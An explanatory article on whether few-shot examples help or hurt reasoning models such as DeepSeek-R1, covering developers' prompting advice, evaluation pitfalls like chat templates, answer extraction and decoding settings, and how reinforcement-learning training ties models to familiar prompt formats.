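# Few-shot and zero-shot prompting in reasoning models, and robustness to input format

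## Zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and reasoning models

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting are two ways of giving a task to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. A zero-shot prompt states the task without any solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, so a "3-shot" prompt has three. From 2020 on, examples usually raised a model's score, and many standard tests included a set of them. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that examples worsened the performance of R1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

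### One question, two prompts

Take a small arithmetic problem. As a zero-shot prompt it could look like this:

```
A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31 rolls.
How many rolls are left? Reply with a single number.
```

And as a 2-shot prompt:

```
Question: A shop has 5 boxes of 8 pens and sells 13 pens.
How many pens are left?
Answer: 27

Question: A library has 3 shelves of 9 books and lends out 6 books.
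How many books are left?
Answer: 21

Question: A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31 rolls.
How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

The right answer is 17 in both cases. The second prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to infer from the two solved problems that it should reply with just a number. This is called in-context learning. Examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

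Those two examples show only answers, while a worked example also shows the reasoning. The pen problem becomes a worked example if "27" is replaced with "5 boxes of 8 pens make 40 pens, and 40 − 13 = 27. The answer is 27." Intermediate reasoning written out before the answer is called a chain of thought. The distinction matters because one kind of example could easily hurt a model's performance when the other does not.

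### Why prompts came to include examples

The habit of putting examples in the prompt goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Until then, people generally adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on a large set of labelled examples. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt, and that it generally did better with them than without. Examples help partly because a model trained only on web pages continues whatever text it is given, and a lone exam question could plausibly be followed by another question. A few solved questions show that an answer should come next and what it should look like.

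In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave large models prompts containing worked examples with the reasoning written out. The models then wrote out their own reasoning and solved many more arithmetic and logic problems. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got much of the same effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Examples had served both to set the form of the answer and to get the model to reason, and this short instruction could largely replace them for the second purpose.

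A reasoning model needs neither the examples nor the sentence. It is a model trained to produce a long chain of thought, unprompted, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first, and R1 followed four months later. The text such a model produces before its final answer is the reasoning trace, and developers count its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Traces vary enormously: a few hundred tokens for one problem and tens of thousands for another, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its documentation for programmers. (OpenAI hides the trace from its customers but bills them for it.)

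The training behind this is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report using this method to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

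DeepSeek also released six distilled models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, in this case R1. These six learned long reasoning by imitation, without trial and error, so a result about one of them may not hold for R1.

### What DeepSeek reported about R1

DeepSeek devotes three sentences to few-shot prompting in a list of R1's limitations. The team found R1 sensitive to prompts during evaluation and wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It therefore recommended that users describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without giving examples.

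"Consistently" suggests that the team made the comparison more than once. But the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't specify the size of the drop, which tests showed it, how many examples were used, or whether the examples included reasoning. The supplement's description of the evaluation prompts doesn't give the size of the drop either, and neither of the paper's two main results tables has both zero-shot and few-shot results for the same test.

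The supplement does show how DeepSeek acted on the finding. Three of its benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) originally came with few-shot prompts: MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects; C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark; and CLUE-WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to in Chinese. DeepSeek "slightly" modified the prompts to make them zero-shot, and R1's published scores on the three benchmarks, 84.0, 91.8 and 92.8, come from the modified versions. DeepSeek's one-sentence explanation is that the chain of thought in few-shot prompts "may hurt" R1.

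This claim is weaker than the one in the main text, because "may hurt" is a precaution and "consistently degrades" is a finding. It is also narrower, because the supplement attributes the possible harm to the reasoning inside worked examples, a distinction the main text doesn't make.

It's also hard to tell how thorough the conversion was. The sample MMLU-Pro prompt in the supplement still begins by referring to multiple-choice questions "with answers", which makes sense only if solved questions follow. An ellipsis follows instead, then the question and "Let's think step by step". The ellipsis might mark where the examples used to be, or it might stand for text that DeepSeek left out to save space.

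The same sample has a second oddity, in answer extraction, the rule a scoring program uses to pick the final answer out of a model's output. The prompt asks the model to finish with "The answer is (X)", but the scoring note underneath says the program looks for a capital letter after "Answer: ". A reply that followed the prompt exactly would fail that rule, so the real program presumably accepted more formats than the note describes. Small mismatches like this can greatly affect a comparison between two prompts, because examples in a prompt change how a model phrases its last line.

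DeepSeek kept the standard prompt with three examples for DROP, a benchmark of questions about long passages, instead of converting it to zero-shot. It reported a 3-shot F1 score of 92.2, where F1 gives partial credit for overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The sample prompt has three passages about American football, each with a question and an answer such as "20", with no reasoning. The new passage is followed by an instruction to think step by step and end with a line that begins "Answer:".

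With a few-shot prompt, R1 scored 92.2 on DROP, the best result in DeepSeek's comparison, ahead of 91.6 for DeepSeek-V3 (the company's general-purpose model, built on the same base) and 90.2 for OpenAI's o1. This fits the supplement's narrower claim, since DROP's examples contain no chain of thought to do any harm. But it doesn't confirm the claim, because without a zero-shot DROP score we can't tell whether R1 would have done better or worse without the examples. R1 beat V3 by only 0.6 points on DROP, compared with 8.1 on MMLU-Pro. The examples may have hurt R1 on DROP, but the smaller gap could also have arisen because V3's score left little room for improvement and questions about a passage may gain less from long reasoning.

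How DeepSeek measured accuracy also bears on any later attempt to check the claim. Many evaluators have a model pick its most probable next token every time, which gives one fairly repeatable answer per question. DeepSeek found that this made long-output models repeat themselves more, and that scores then varied a lot between saved versions of the same model. So it let R1 choose tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), drew $k$ responses to each question, and averaged:

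$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. DeepSeek typically set $k$ between 4 and 64, depending on the size of the test, with 64 for AIME and 16 for MATH, another mathematics benchmark. It capped each response at 32,768 tokens. An evaluator who draws a single response per question gets a much noisier estimate, and on a small test the noise alone can produce an apparent drop of several points.

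### What other developers advise

Companies that sell reasoning models disagree in their published guides about whether prompts should include examples, and at least one company has changed its advice. If examples hurt reasoning models in general, these companies should be telling customers to leave them out.

OpenAI's early advice comes closest to DeepSeek's. Its *Reasoning best practices*, a guide written for o-series models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a zero-shot prompt first and adding examples only if needed, mainly when the output has complicated requirements. Any examples should match the instructions closely, since discrepancies between the two "may produce poor results". The guide also advises against "think step by step", which it calls unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. OpenAI is milder than DeepSeek about examples, since it treats them as often unnecessary and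 warns only against those that contradict the rest of the prompt.

OpenAI's later guides are less consistent. *Prompt engineering*, from the time of GPT-5.5, presents few-shot learning as a normal way to steer a model, recommends a diverse range of examples, and includes a sample prompt that uses them to teach a model to label product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The companion page on reasoning models, from the same period, advises developers to supply the task, the constraints and the output format, but does not list examples.

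OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* then recommends leaner prompts. According to the guide, removing repeated instructions and examples can help, but developers should keep examples that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every request) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. The leaner prompts were simpler in several ways at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing examples. The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on few-shot examples.

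Google's recommendation is nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which covers its Gemini models up to Gemini 3, tells developers to "always include few-shot examples" and says prompts without them are likely to be less effective. It also suggests that clear enough examples can replace the instructions, although Google's *Include few-shot examples*, a page for its cloud customers, advises always accompanying examples with clear instructions. The only caution about quantity in *Prompt design strategies* is that too many examples may cause the model to overfit, meaning that it copies their particulars too closely. The guide's section on Gemini 3, a reasoning model, makes no exception to the general rule.

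Anthropic's advice on few-shot prompting has become more mixed. In 2024 it told developers to include three to five examples and promised that "More examples = better performance". Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, drops that slogan but still says that a few well-crafted examples improve accuracy and consistency. The guide also addresses the use of examples with reasoning models, which DeepSeek warned about. It says that "Multishot examples work with thinking", where "thinking" means the reasoning trace, and that worked examples shape how the model approaches similar problems there. Anthropic recommends presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. The guide covers Claude Fable 5.2 and other models whose reasoning can't be switched off, so this advice is not just carried over from an older kind of model.

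By contrast, in another Anthropic page, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, writes that showing the newest models examples of how to use a tool confines them to "a certain exploration space". He recommends giving the tool self-explanatory options instead. For example, a to-do list tool whose status field allows only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" hints at how to use it. His team removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. But the team cut rules and repetitions as well as examples, so the result, like OpenAI's figures for leaner prompts, doesn't isolate the effect of removing examples.

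Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Much of the product advice is about getting output in the right form, such as one-word labels, a house style or a particular data structure, and examples show a form efficiently. DeepSeek, by contrast, was scoring whether exam answers were correct. A model could follow the format of three examples perfectly and still reason worse because of them.

Anthropic's advice on worked examples is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's because it covers accuracy and reasoning as well as form. The most likely explanation is that the models differ. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while Anthropic is describing models from late 2026 that it trained by its own methods. None of the companies supports its advice on examples by reporting zero-shot and few-shot scores for the same model on the same test, so the guides are better evidence of what developers believe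 than of how examples affect performance.

### What remains to settle

The drop may not be caused by the examples, because few-shot and zero-shot prompts rarely differ only in the examples. Software wraps the user's and the assistant's turns in fixed markers, called the chat template, before a chat model reads them. An evaluator can place the examples inside one turn or spread them over several. Adding examples often changes the instructions and the expected last line too. These are all part of the prompt format, which is everything about a prompt that can change while the task stays the same. An evaluator who changes several of them at once can't attribute the result to the examples.

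If examples still lower R1's score in a fair comparison, there are several possible explanations. R1 may work best with the kind of prompt it was trained on, the reasoning in worked examples may mislead it, or any long stretch of extra text may lower its score. These explanations lead to different predictions. For instance, if extra text is the cause, irrelevant paragraphs should lower the score about as much as examples do. Any explanation must also be consistent with the studies in which examples raise a reasoning model's score.

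Adding three correct examples to a prompt lowers the model's measured ability, even though the question is no harder and the model's weights haven't changed. A model's robustness to prompt format can be measured by its format spread, the gap between its best and worst scores across formats that pose the same task. A published benchmark score normally comes from one format, so it is little evidence of the model's ability until someone has measured that spread.

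## How prompt templates and answer scoring distort the comparison

An evaluator tests whether examples hurt a model by running the same questions with and without them and comparing the scores. Turning each question into a score takes several pieces of software, and any of them can affect the two prompts differently. In one study, a common scoring rule made examples appear to help models that didn't need them. In another, adding one example raised a reasoning model's score more than fivefold, probably because the template and settings had made it perform so poorly without examples.

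### From question to score

The baker in the previous section's question makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 31 and has 17 left. Software should wrap this question in the model's chat template before sending it. Some evaluators skip this step and send plain text, with "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. The model can still continue the text, but the prompt lacks the markers that normally come before a reply or, in a reasoning model, before a reasoning trace. Solved examples partly make up for this by showing how the text should continue, so a missing template should lower the zero-shot score more than the few-shot score.

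Next, the model writes its reply under settings that the evaluator chooses, including the temperature and a limit on output length. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the length limit gives no answer and scores zero on that question. Anything in the prompt that shortens the reply, as short worked examples often do, makes reaching the limit less likely.

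Finally, a program has to find the answer in the reply. Here are two invented replies, both correct:

```
Without examples:  4 × 12 = 48, so \boxed{17} rolls are left out of 48.
With examples:     4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 31 = 17. The answer is 17.
```

The model solved the problem both times, but the scores depend on how a program extracts the answer. A program that takes the last number gets 48 from the first reply and 17 from the second, so the examples seem to help. One that accepts only a number inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a formula, gets 17 from the first reply and nothing from the second, so the examples seem to hurt.

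### A scoring rule that favoured examples

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source evaluation tools such as OpenCompass and Open-Instruct used the last-number rule to score GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems. The paper's prompts told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Without examples, models often did so but still lost the point. In one case the model correctly boxed 6, but the program extracted 12.

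The team tested models including Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral. All were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow instructions. None was a reasoning model, so the study provides no direct evidence about R1, but it does show how much of the benefit of examples can come from the scoring program.

With the original scoring, few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot prompts on GSM8K. When the team changed the scoring program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot score rose above all the others. This comparison is a little unfair because the team corrected the scoring only for the zero-shot prompt. But the team's later experiments used the corrected scoring throughout, and zero-shot prompts still compared well with few-shot prompts.

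In those experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight worked examples and tried seven ways of choosing them, from random selection to methods that favour complicated or varied problems. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. For recent models, few-shot scores were mostly equal to or below the zero-shot score, whichever selection method the team used. On GSM8K, four or six complex examples did sometimes beat the zero-shot prompt, but only by around 0.2 percentage points. When the team varied the number of examples on MATH, nearly every few-shot setting did worse than zero-shot.

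By contrast, weaker and older models such as Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B gained substantially from examples, even with the scoring corrected. These gains can't come from the last-number rule, so the examples were probably supplying reasoning steps that the models couldn't produce reliably. Size alone doesn't explain which models gain, since Qwen2.5 1.5B did best with no examples, while the much larger but older Llama 2 7B needed them. The gains in older models also explain why few-shot prompting made sense when the practice began.

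To find out what the examples contributed, the team replaced parts of them with "xxx", using the original scoring, under which examples still seemed to help. Replacing only the example questions lowered scores a little. Replacing the solutions too, so that only the closing phrase "So the answer is ..." remained, lowered them further. Replacing that phrase as well brought scores back down to the uncorrected zero-shot level. This is roughly what we'd expect if the examples mainly taught models to end their replies in a form the scoring program could read.

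A second set of ablations (experiments that remove or damage one ingredient at a time) used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. This time the team left the example questions intact and damaged the solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In most settings accuracy barely changed, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half of each solution missing. This was true for ordinary worked examples and for longer ones written by R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model. Intact examples from the stronger models beat the ordinary ones. Six from Qwen2.5-Max took the 72B model past its zero-shot score on MATH, but this was unusual.

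The examples clearly changed what the models did on individual questions, so Cheng and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that strong models tend to ignore them. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both groups. Adding the examples fixed 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones, changing the outcome on one problem in seven. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a side effect that hardly moves the average, and they are right about the average.

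The scoring error in this study lowers zero-shot scores, so it would hide the kind of harm from examples that DeepSeek reported. An evaluator who requires a boxed answer but shows examples without boxes would make the opposite error and lower few-shot scores. DeepSeek's published description isn't detailed enough to show whether something like this second error contributed to R1's drop.

### A weak baseline for reasoning models

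Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, tested reasoning models and found that examples help. To check DeepSeek's warning about R1, they ran five of its distilled models and two other models on six mathematics benchmarks. Each model received the question alone, the question followed by "Let's think step by step", or five worked examples followed by the question. Adding the phrase or the examples improved accuracy in 72% of cases.

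Some of the largest gains were on the 2024 AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 10.0% with no example, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The authors conclude that a single example is best, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores with one and five examples differ by just four problems.

This would be strong evidence against DeepSeek's advice if 10.0% were a fair score for the model without examples. But DeepSeek's own figure for the same model on the same test, in the results published with *DeepSeek-R1*, is 72.6%. The other distilled models show similar gaps. In this table of AIME 2024 scores, the first three columns of figures come from Ge and colleagues:

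| Distilled model | No example | One example | Five examples | DeepSeek's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 33.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 72.6% |
| Llama 8B | 36.7% | not reported | 23.3% | 50.4% |

Even the best few-shot result for the 32B model is 16 points below DeepSeek's reported score. Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but outsiders have reproduced some of DeepSeek's. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran many open models with suitable chat templates and settings, averaging ten runs on AIME. They got 28.7% for the 1.5B model and 52.3% for the 7B model, close to DeepSeek's 28.9% and 55.5%. The zero-shot scores of 3.3% and 6.7% are therefore the anomalous ones.

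The most likely explanation is that Ge and colleagues ran the models in a way that made the zero-shot baseline far too weak, and the examples recovered some of the lost performance. This is an inference from several details of the experiment, since nobody in these studies reran the comparison with the proper template and temperature.

One source of distortion is the prompt template, which for the Qwen-based models was the bare "Question:" and "Answer:" text described above. R1 and its early relatives were especially likely to be affected because they didn't always start reasoning without help. A page on NVIDIA's site about R1-0528, the May 2025 update, says users no longer have to add the marker that opens the reasoning trace to force the model to think. In Ge and colleagues' results on MATH, many zero-shot replies had fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, which means the models were hardly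 reasoning before they answered competition problems.

The other likely cause is greedy decoding. DeepSeek's model card for *DeepSeek-R1* recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, for benchmarking as well as ordinary use, to prevent endless repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 replies to each problem from two years of AIME at several temperatures. They counted a reply as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, the 1.5B distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of its replies and the 32B model in 37%. Raising the temperature mostly removed the loops.

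Ge and colleagues may have observed the same looping. They counted "reflections", phrases such as "Wait" that signal the model is checking itself, and found that the 32B model averaged 414 per AIME problem without examples and 2.6 with five. They interpret the high count as overthinking, which they say the examples fixed. But hundreds of "Wait"s in one reply could easily be a loop, and looping depends largely on the temperature setting.

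Greedy decoding can't explain the whole drop, though. If 37% of the 32B model's replies looped, and all of them would otherwise have been right, its score would fall from about 73% to about 36%. The measured score was 10%, so the bare wrapper either lowered the score a lot by itself or made the looping much worse.

The models also improved a lot without any examples. On MATH, the 32B model scored 42.3% with the bare question, 75.6% with "Let's think step by step" and 79.0% with five examples. On AMC 2023, another competition, it scored 20.0%, 55.0% and 57.5%. The phrase alone produced nearly all of the improvement, so a better zero-shot prompt could do most of what the examples did on these tests. On AIME, the phrase raised the score only from 10.0% to 13.3%, and the model needed examples to improve further, at least under these settings.

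The Llama-based 8B model was the only distilled model in the study that did worse on AIME with examples, falling from 36.7% to 23.3%. It also fell on AMC 2023, from 62.5% to 50.0%, and on GSM8K, from 78.2% to 69.1%. Its wrapper used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:", which is closer to how a chat begins. Without examples, it beat the 32B model on AIME by more than 26 points, although it trails by 22 points in DeepSeek's own tests. It also produced far fewer reflections per AIME problem, about 60. Examples therefore hurt the model with the healthiest baseline, as we'd expect if the other models' gains came from repairing a broken baseline.

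However, this is only one model, and it differs from the others in both its wrapper and its underlying Llama model. The AIME drop is four problems out of 30, and the same model improved with examples on MATH and on a set of SAT questions. These results only suggest that examples can hurt a distilled model.

The easier benchmarks have a separate problem, which is a low output limit. On GSM8K, SAT questions and ASDiv, another set of simple word problems, Ge and colleagues stopped each reply after 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 32,768. A model that rambles or loops on an easy problem will hit the lower limit before it answers. With five worked examples, by contrast, many of the correct replies on MATH had only around 100 tokens of reasoning, which fits easily within the limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a range of output limits on three models descended from R1, including the 1.5B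 and 7B distilled models, and found their scores extremely sensitive to the limit. Some of the apparent gain on the easy benchmarks, such as the 1.5B model's rise from 5.7% to 31.3% on GSM8K, may simply come from more replies reaching an answer before the cutoff.

These problems don't invalidate the few-shot scores, and someone who has to run these models with plain-text prompts and greedy decoding should probably include an example. But the study used the models badly in both conditions, so it can't tell us whether examples help a reasoning model that is working normally.

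### One message or several turns

Ge and colleagues put the examples and the question in one block of text. With a chat template, an evaluator can instead present each example as an earlier exchange, with the problem in a user turn and the solution in an assistant turn. The solutions then have the same form as the model's own earlier answers. Both versions appear as "3-shot" or "5-shot" in a table of results, even though the prompts differ.

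With reasoning models, the second version can strip the reasoning from worked examples. Reasoning traces are long, and a chat that kept all of them would soon run out of room, so some chat templates delete the trace from earlier assistant turns and keep only the final reply. Suppose an evaluator uses the worked example about pens from the previous section and stores "5 boxes of 8 pens make 40 pens, and 40 − 13 = 27" as the trace and "The answer is 27" as the reply. The model may see only the reply, so the evaluator would be testing examples with bare answers while believing that the prompt contains worked examples.

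This matters especially for DeepSeek's claim, because its supplement attributes the harm to the chain of thought in the examples. A test that accidentally deletes the chain of thought could find no harm and seem to refute the claim without testing it. Putting the reasoning in the visible reply or in a single user message avoids this deletion, but the model might still treat a solution supplied by the user differently from one that seems to be its own.

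Some evaluators put examples in the system prompt instead. In the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek advises against using a system prompt and recommends putting all instructions in the user's message. According to the R1-0528 page on NVIDIA's site, system prompts are fine for that version. A few-shot prompt that follows the developer's instructions for R1-0528 could therefore violate them for the original R1. The simplest precaution is to print and read the exact text the model receives after the template is applied.

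### The same error in studies of training

Weak baselines are also a problem outside few-shot prompting research. Many papers report that a new form of reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, measuring the improvement from the model's score before training. If a poor prompt or an overly strict scoring program lowers that initial score, training can raise the score just by teaching the model to write in the expected format.

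Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this in seven widely shared papers in 2025. They compared each paper's starting scores with those reported by the models' developers or by standardised evaluations, and found most of them much too low. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does in a proper evaluation. They suspect wrong prompt formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and overly short output limits. They also point out that few-shot prompting can help an untrained model follow the format without further training, so a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting.

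*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, when the training rewarded answers at random. Rewarding correct answers gained 28.8 points. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before this training. Measured from that higher score, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct ones.

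That subtraction isn't conclusive either, because the two starting scores come from different evaluation set-ups. The better set-up might also have raised the scores after training, in which case the original gains would hold. Settling this would require running the trained and untrained models through the same evaluation, but the trained weights hadn't been released, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask for weights and individual model outputs. Their evidence casts doubt on the reported gains but doesn't show what the real gains were.

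Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models before and after training in the same set-up when they could get the weights. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% from further training of the 1.5B distilled model, but the rerun found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, did improve clearly, so further training can help. The team recommends using each instruction-tuned model's own chat template and a scoring program that recognises equivalent answers in different forms. Omitting the template lowered scores most for instruction-tuned models, though base models, which have only learned to continue text, may do better without one.

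Base models, which many of these studies start from, are even harder to score. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with the wrong option, "C", followed by an explanation of why C was wrong. A program that reads only the first letter would count this as a reasoning failure. But the model was producing plausible text, perhaps from a lesson about common mistakes, and its training had never rewarded it for putting the right answer first.

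*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that evaluators often give the trained model and its baseline different computing budgets, which makes the comparison unfair. It also describes how training can turn abstentions into confident answers. On a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses more will gain some points without having learned to solve anything new.

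## How training by reinforcement learning ties a model to its usual prompts

If examples still lower R1's score when the template, temperature and scoring are right, a natural explanation is R1's training. Its reinforcement learning used mostly single questions, so a prompt that opens with several solved problems is unlike most of the prompts in that training. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed, and some of the best evidence comes from models that had no reinforcement learning.

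### One step of R1-Zero's training

R1-Zero is the simplest case because DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, every training question went into the only slot of the same template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks and then answers, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek added no advice on how to reason because it wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

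In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 replies to each, at a temperature of 1. A program gave each reply an accuracy reward if the answer was right and a format reward if the reasoning was inside its tags, and added the two with equal weight. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each reply with the other replies to the same question. Reply $i$, with total reward $r_i$, got the advantage

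$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take the baker's question again, whose answer is 17, and suppose each reward is worth 1 point. Four replies reach 17 and use the tags, so they get 2 points each. Eleven use the tags but get the answer wrong, for 1 point each. The last one reaches 17 but forgets the tags, so it also gets 1 point. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives:

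```
Right answer, with tags (4 replies):     (2 − 1.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73
Wrong answer, with tags (11 replies):    (1 − 1.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58
Right answer, without tags (1 reply):    (1 − 1.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58
```

In this example, training discourages the correct reply without tags as much as the wrong ones. If all 16 replies had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

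DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million replies, each to a single question in the same template.

### What the objective leaves out

The quantity that GRPO maximises is an average over the training questions:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim P(Q)}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

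Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. The questions are drawn from the training set, written $q\sim P(Q)$, so how well the model answers a few-shot prompt with three solved problems affects $J$ only if the training set contains prompts like that.

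The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model doesn't protect the base model's few-shot ability either. It compares the two only on replies to the training questions, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. So the objective doesn't directly reward or preserve good answers to few-shot prompts. Those answers can still get better or worse, because the same weights produce the replies to every prompt.

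DeepSeek's description of its reinforcement learning data mentions no prompts with solved problems ahead of the question. The 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions are mostly short, averaging 122 and 161 tokens respectively. The 17,000 programming problems are a partial exception, since each typically includes several examples of an input and the correct output. These examples clarify the problem to be solved, whereas a few-shot prompt shows solutions to other problems. Still, many of R1's training prompts contained examples of some sort, so a few-shot prompt isn't completely unlike them.

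This suggests the hypothesis that a few-shot prompt lies outside the training distribution (the range of prompts the model trained on), where training has not made its long reasoning reliable. The examples may also pull the model back towards the base model's habit of continuing a text in the style in which it began. Reinforcement learning made long, self-checking reasoning the usual continuation of one template, but after three short textbook solutions, a fourth short solution may still be the most likely continuation.

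The very short reasoning that Ge and colleagues saw in distilled models after five worked examples fits the second part, although their set-up was poor. DeepSeek used this effect when it prepared training data for R1. To get concise responses to sums such as 1 + 1, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 with worked examples of trivial additions, each with two or three sentences of reasoning.

The two parts lead to different predictions. If the harm comes from unfamiliarity, any strange text before the question should lower the score. If it comes from the pull towards an older style, the content of the examples should matter, and examples with long reasoning in R1's own style should do less damage than short ones.

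### A controlled experiment with small models

Nobody outside DeepSeek can check exactly what data R1 was trained on. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on artificial data they fully controlled.

The data consisted of chains of letters with numerical values. In one chain, B is always A plus 1 and C is always B plus 2, so if A is 100, B is 101 and C is 103. In training, the models saw only short fragments of a chain, such as A and B, mixed with irrelevant letters. Many training documents contained several sequences with the same order of letters, which gave the models practice in using examples. In the test, they had to produce a whole chain.

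Without examples, the models mostly failed. They could calculate each value but could not identify which letter came next. A single example supplied the order, and accuracy rose sharply. With more examples, accuracy levelled off, and in some set-ups a second, third or fourth example lowered it.

Yin and Wang attribute this to each extra example making the prompt less like a training document, because every example is a complete chain, which the models never saw in training. The extra examples also add no useful information, since one example already reveals the full order of the letters.

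To check this, they took four set-ups in which accuracy had fallen after one example and varied the length of the test chains. In one, the training fragments had three letters and the test chains had between three and eight. Extra examples did no harm when the test chains were about as long as the fragments, but the decline became clearer with longer chains, as the explanation predicts. Longer chains also make the prompts longer, though, so prompt length may account for some of the decline.

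The experiment supports the general idea that unfamiliar examples can hurt even when they are correct. But it's weak evidence about R1, because the models tested learned by predicting the next token, without reinforcement learning. They also did worst with no examples, while DeepSeek recommends using R1 without any.

### How templates change scores before and after training

Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models that many researchers use as a starting point for reinforcement learning, come closer to R1's situation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two of its base models with four kinds of prompt. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning:

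| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Both models scored around 14 points lower with examples than with the bare question, so examples can lower a model's score even without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions followed directly by their answers, with no template in between. If so, the bare question is the prompt most like their training data, and the results support the idea that models do best on familiar prompts.

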